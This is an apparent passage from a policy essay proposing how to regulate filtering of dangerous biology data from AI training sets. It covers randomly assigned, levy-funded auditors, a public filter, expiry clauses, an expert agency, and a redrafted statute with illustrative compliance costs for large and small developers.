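Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that developers covered by the Illinois law will hire their own auditors. The law sets rules for the auditor's independence and experience, and requires a developer to keep each unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But an auditor that meets every independence rule may still want the developer to hire it again next year. The audits also check companies against "their own standards", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

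Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would remove their hope of being rehired by the company they audit. The Gujarat pollution trial is good evidence that such changes can make audits more truthful, although it combined them with repeat measurements and a bonus for accuracy. Both additions would also work well in audits of a data filter. A second team could re-examine a random fifth of the first auditor's samples, and the fund could pay more to auditors whose results the second team confirmed.

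A common fund can also reduce the burden on small firms. Suppose ten developers have $100 billion in combined revenue and each audit costs $2 million. A levy of 0.02% of revenue would pay for all ten audits. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay $100,000 instead of $2 million, and one with $50 billion would pay $10 million. Large companies would object, correctly, that they were subsidizing their competitors.

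Few firms can currently audit a training run, so a lottery for assigning auditors would be easy to manipulate. If the rules excluded any auditor that had done other business with the developer, the developer could disqualify each auditor it feared by giving it a small consulting contract. Barring every auditor in the lottery from selling other services to any covered developer would be safer. Companies would then try to influence which auditors get onto the list.

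### Public tools and expiry dates

A government could pay for a filter and let anyone use it. Filtering needs little computing, so developers would save mainly on staff to build, test and update the filter. Testing it also requires a collection of dangerous documents, and it is better if start-ups don't each assemble their own. A public laboratory could hold the collection, run the filter on developers' data and test their models.

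A public filter addresses the incumbency objection better than an exemption does, because small developers would still filter their data. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from the cost of research filters and not from a public service in operation. Publishing the list of forbidden terms would also create a security problem by helping people find text that the filter misses. Large laboratories could capture the tool by donating their own filter, which would fit their data better than other developers' data. A developer could also run an outdated public filter just to have a record of filtering.

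An expiry date makes a law less likely to keep requiring an outdated method. Schuett and colleagues note that much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests had relied on human feedback, but that research in 2024 suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour might work better. Researchers have improved filters at least as fast as these refusal methods. If a law required a particular filter for only 18 months, officials would have to review the evidence again before renewing the requirement.

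Each renewal is also another chance to lobby. If the whole duty expires, companies that dislike it only have to delay the renewal vote to end it, which makes corrosive capture easier. It would be better for only the named method to expire, so that developers would still have to reach the required result.

### A public expert agency

Every design so far needs officials who can recognize a bad filter, a weak test or a lazy auditor. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create an expert technology agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They argue that FINRA, the model for the AI companies' planned standards body, can function only because a government agency supervises it and nearly a century of securities law supports it.

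They also describe what happened without such an agency in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Such private bargaining favours companies that can get a meeting at the White House.

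An agency with its own engineers would depend less on what developers chose to tell it. As a cheap first step, Hadfield proposes that developers register their most advanced models and confidentially tell the government about the training data, tests and known risks. Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model. A registry would let officials compare several companies' accounts of the same kind of filter.

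The agency would need far more people than AI regulators have now. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies, while the European unit that evaluates AI models began enforcement with 36 staff. Laboratories could still capture the agency by hiring its engineers, as law firms hire patent examiners. The agency's responsibility for competition might help, because some of its staff would be checking for rules that shut out newcomers.

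### A redrafted duty to filter biology data

A simple filtering law might require developers to remove documents on dangerous biology from their pretraining data and keep records of doing so. A developer could comply with a weak filter, and a start-up would pay as much as a large laboratory to build one. The version below combines several of the designs. Its numbers are only illustrative.

1. A company that, together with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on AI development last year must meet this duty for every general-purpose model it trains. A smaller company must meet it only for a model that cost at least $10 million to train and whose weights it will release.
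2. Before release, the model must score below a published mark on secret questions about listed biological dangers. When an inspector fine-tunes it on the missing material, it must also take at least a set number of steps to learn it.
3. A developer may use the free public filter or any other method. If it ran the public filter correctly and the model still fails, it must add safeguards before release but pays no fine.
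4. The developer must record the filter's settings, the share of documents removed, and random samples of what it removed and kept. It must report any change to the filter within seven days.
5. The agency chooses an auditor by lot and pays the auditor from a levy on revenue. A second team repeats a fifth of the checks.
6. The agency has 30 days to object. If it does not, the developer may release the model, but the agency can still act on problems it finds later.
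7. The agency's approval of the public filter expires after 18 months unless it publishes new evidence that the filter works. The duty in clause 2 does not expire.
8. The agency publishes every draft of the filter, the topic list and the pass marks, with dangerous details removed, and a record of what each company asked it to change.

The first clause is stricter for open-weight models because nobody can recall them or block a user's requests after release. Clause 4 addresses the kind of problem that occurred at Boeing, which changed its design without updating the documents. The last clause would give outsiders much of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires, though it wouldn't prevent lobbying.

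The table gives rough costs for one model. It assumes a large laboratory with $10 billion in revenue that spends $1 billion training on 30 trillion tokens, and a small company with $50 million in revenue that spends $10 million training on 5 trillion. It scales the filter's computing cost in proportion to the number of tokens, starting from the roughly $11,500 that the *Deep Ignorance* filter needed for 550 billion.

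| Cost | Large laboratory | Small open-weight company |
|---|---|---|
| Running the public filter | $630,000 | $100,000 |
| Staff (two engineers; half of one) | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Audit levy at 0.02% of revenue | $2 million | $10,000 |
| Cost of capital during a 30-day wait, at 10% a year | $8.2 million | $82,000 |
| Total | $11.6 million | about $390,000 |
| Share of revenue | 0.12% | 0.8% |

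The small company still pays nearly seven times as large a share of its revenue. If it had to employ two engineers to build its own filter and hire its own auditor for $2 million, it would pay about $3 million, or 6% of its revenue. The redraft therefore considerably weakens the incumbency objection but doesn't remove it. Taxpayers would also pay for the public filter and the agency.

Developers are less certain of complying than under the simple law, where running a filter was enough. A company could run the approved filter, spend $1 billion on training and still fail the test. The exemption from fines helps, and so would letting developers submit a small model, trained on the same data, before the main run. But a small model's result might not hold for a large one, and the extra safeguards might not be enough for a company that had planned to release the weights.

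The rule would also delay releases by up to a month, which could matter far more to a start-up with one product than to a laboratory with ten. Shortening the review to a week would cut the large laboratory's waiting cost from $8.2 million to about $1.9 million, but would give the auditor much less time to find faults. A filter strict enough to pass would probably also remove some papers useful to biologists. Exempting unfiltered models that only vetted researchers can use would reduce that loss, but would give companies another definition to lobby over.

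The pass mark in clause 2 is the weakest part of the redraft. Researchers have published relearning tests only on models much smaller than frontier models, so the agency would have to ask the large laboratories how quickly their models relearn. A laboratory that wanted an easy standard could submit its worst results, and one with an excellent filter could push for a mark that its rivals would fail to meet. The agency could check their figures by training its own filtered models, but one frontier-scale model might cost $1 billion.
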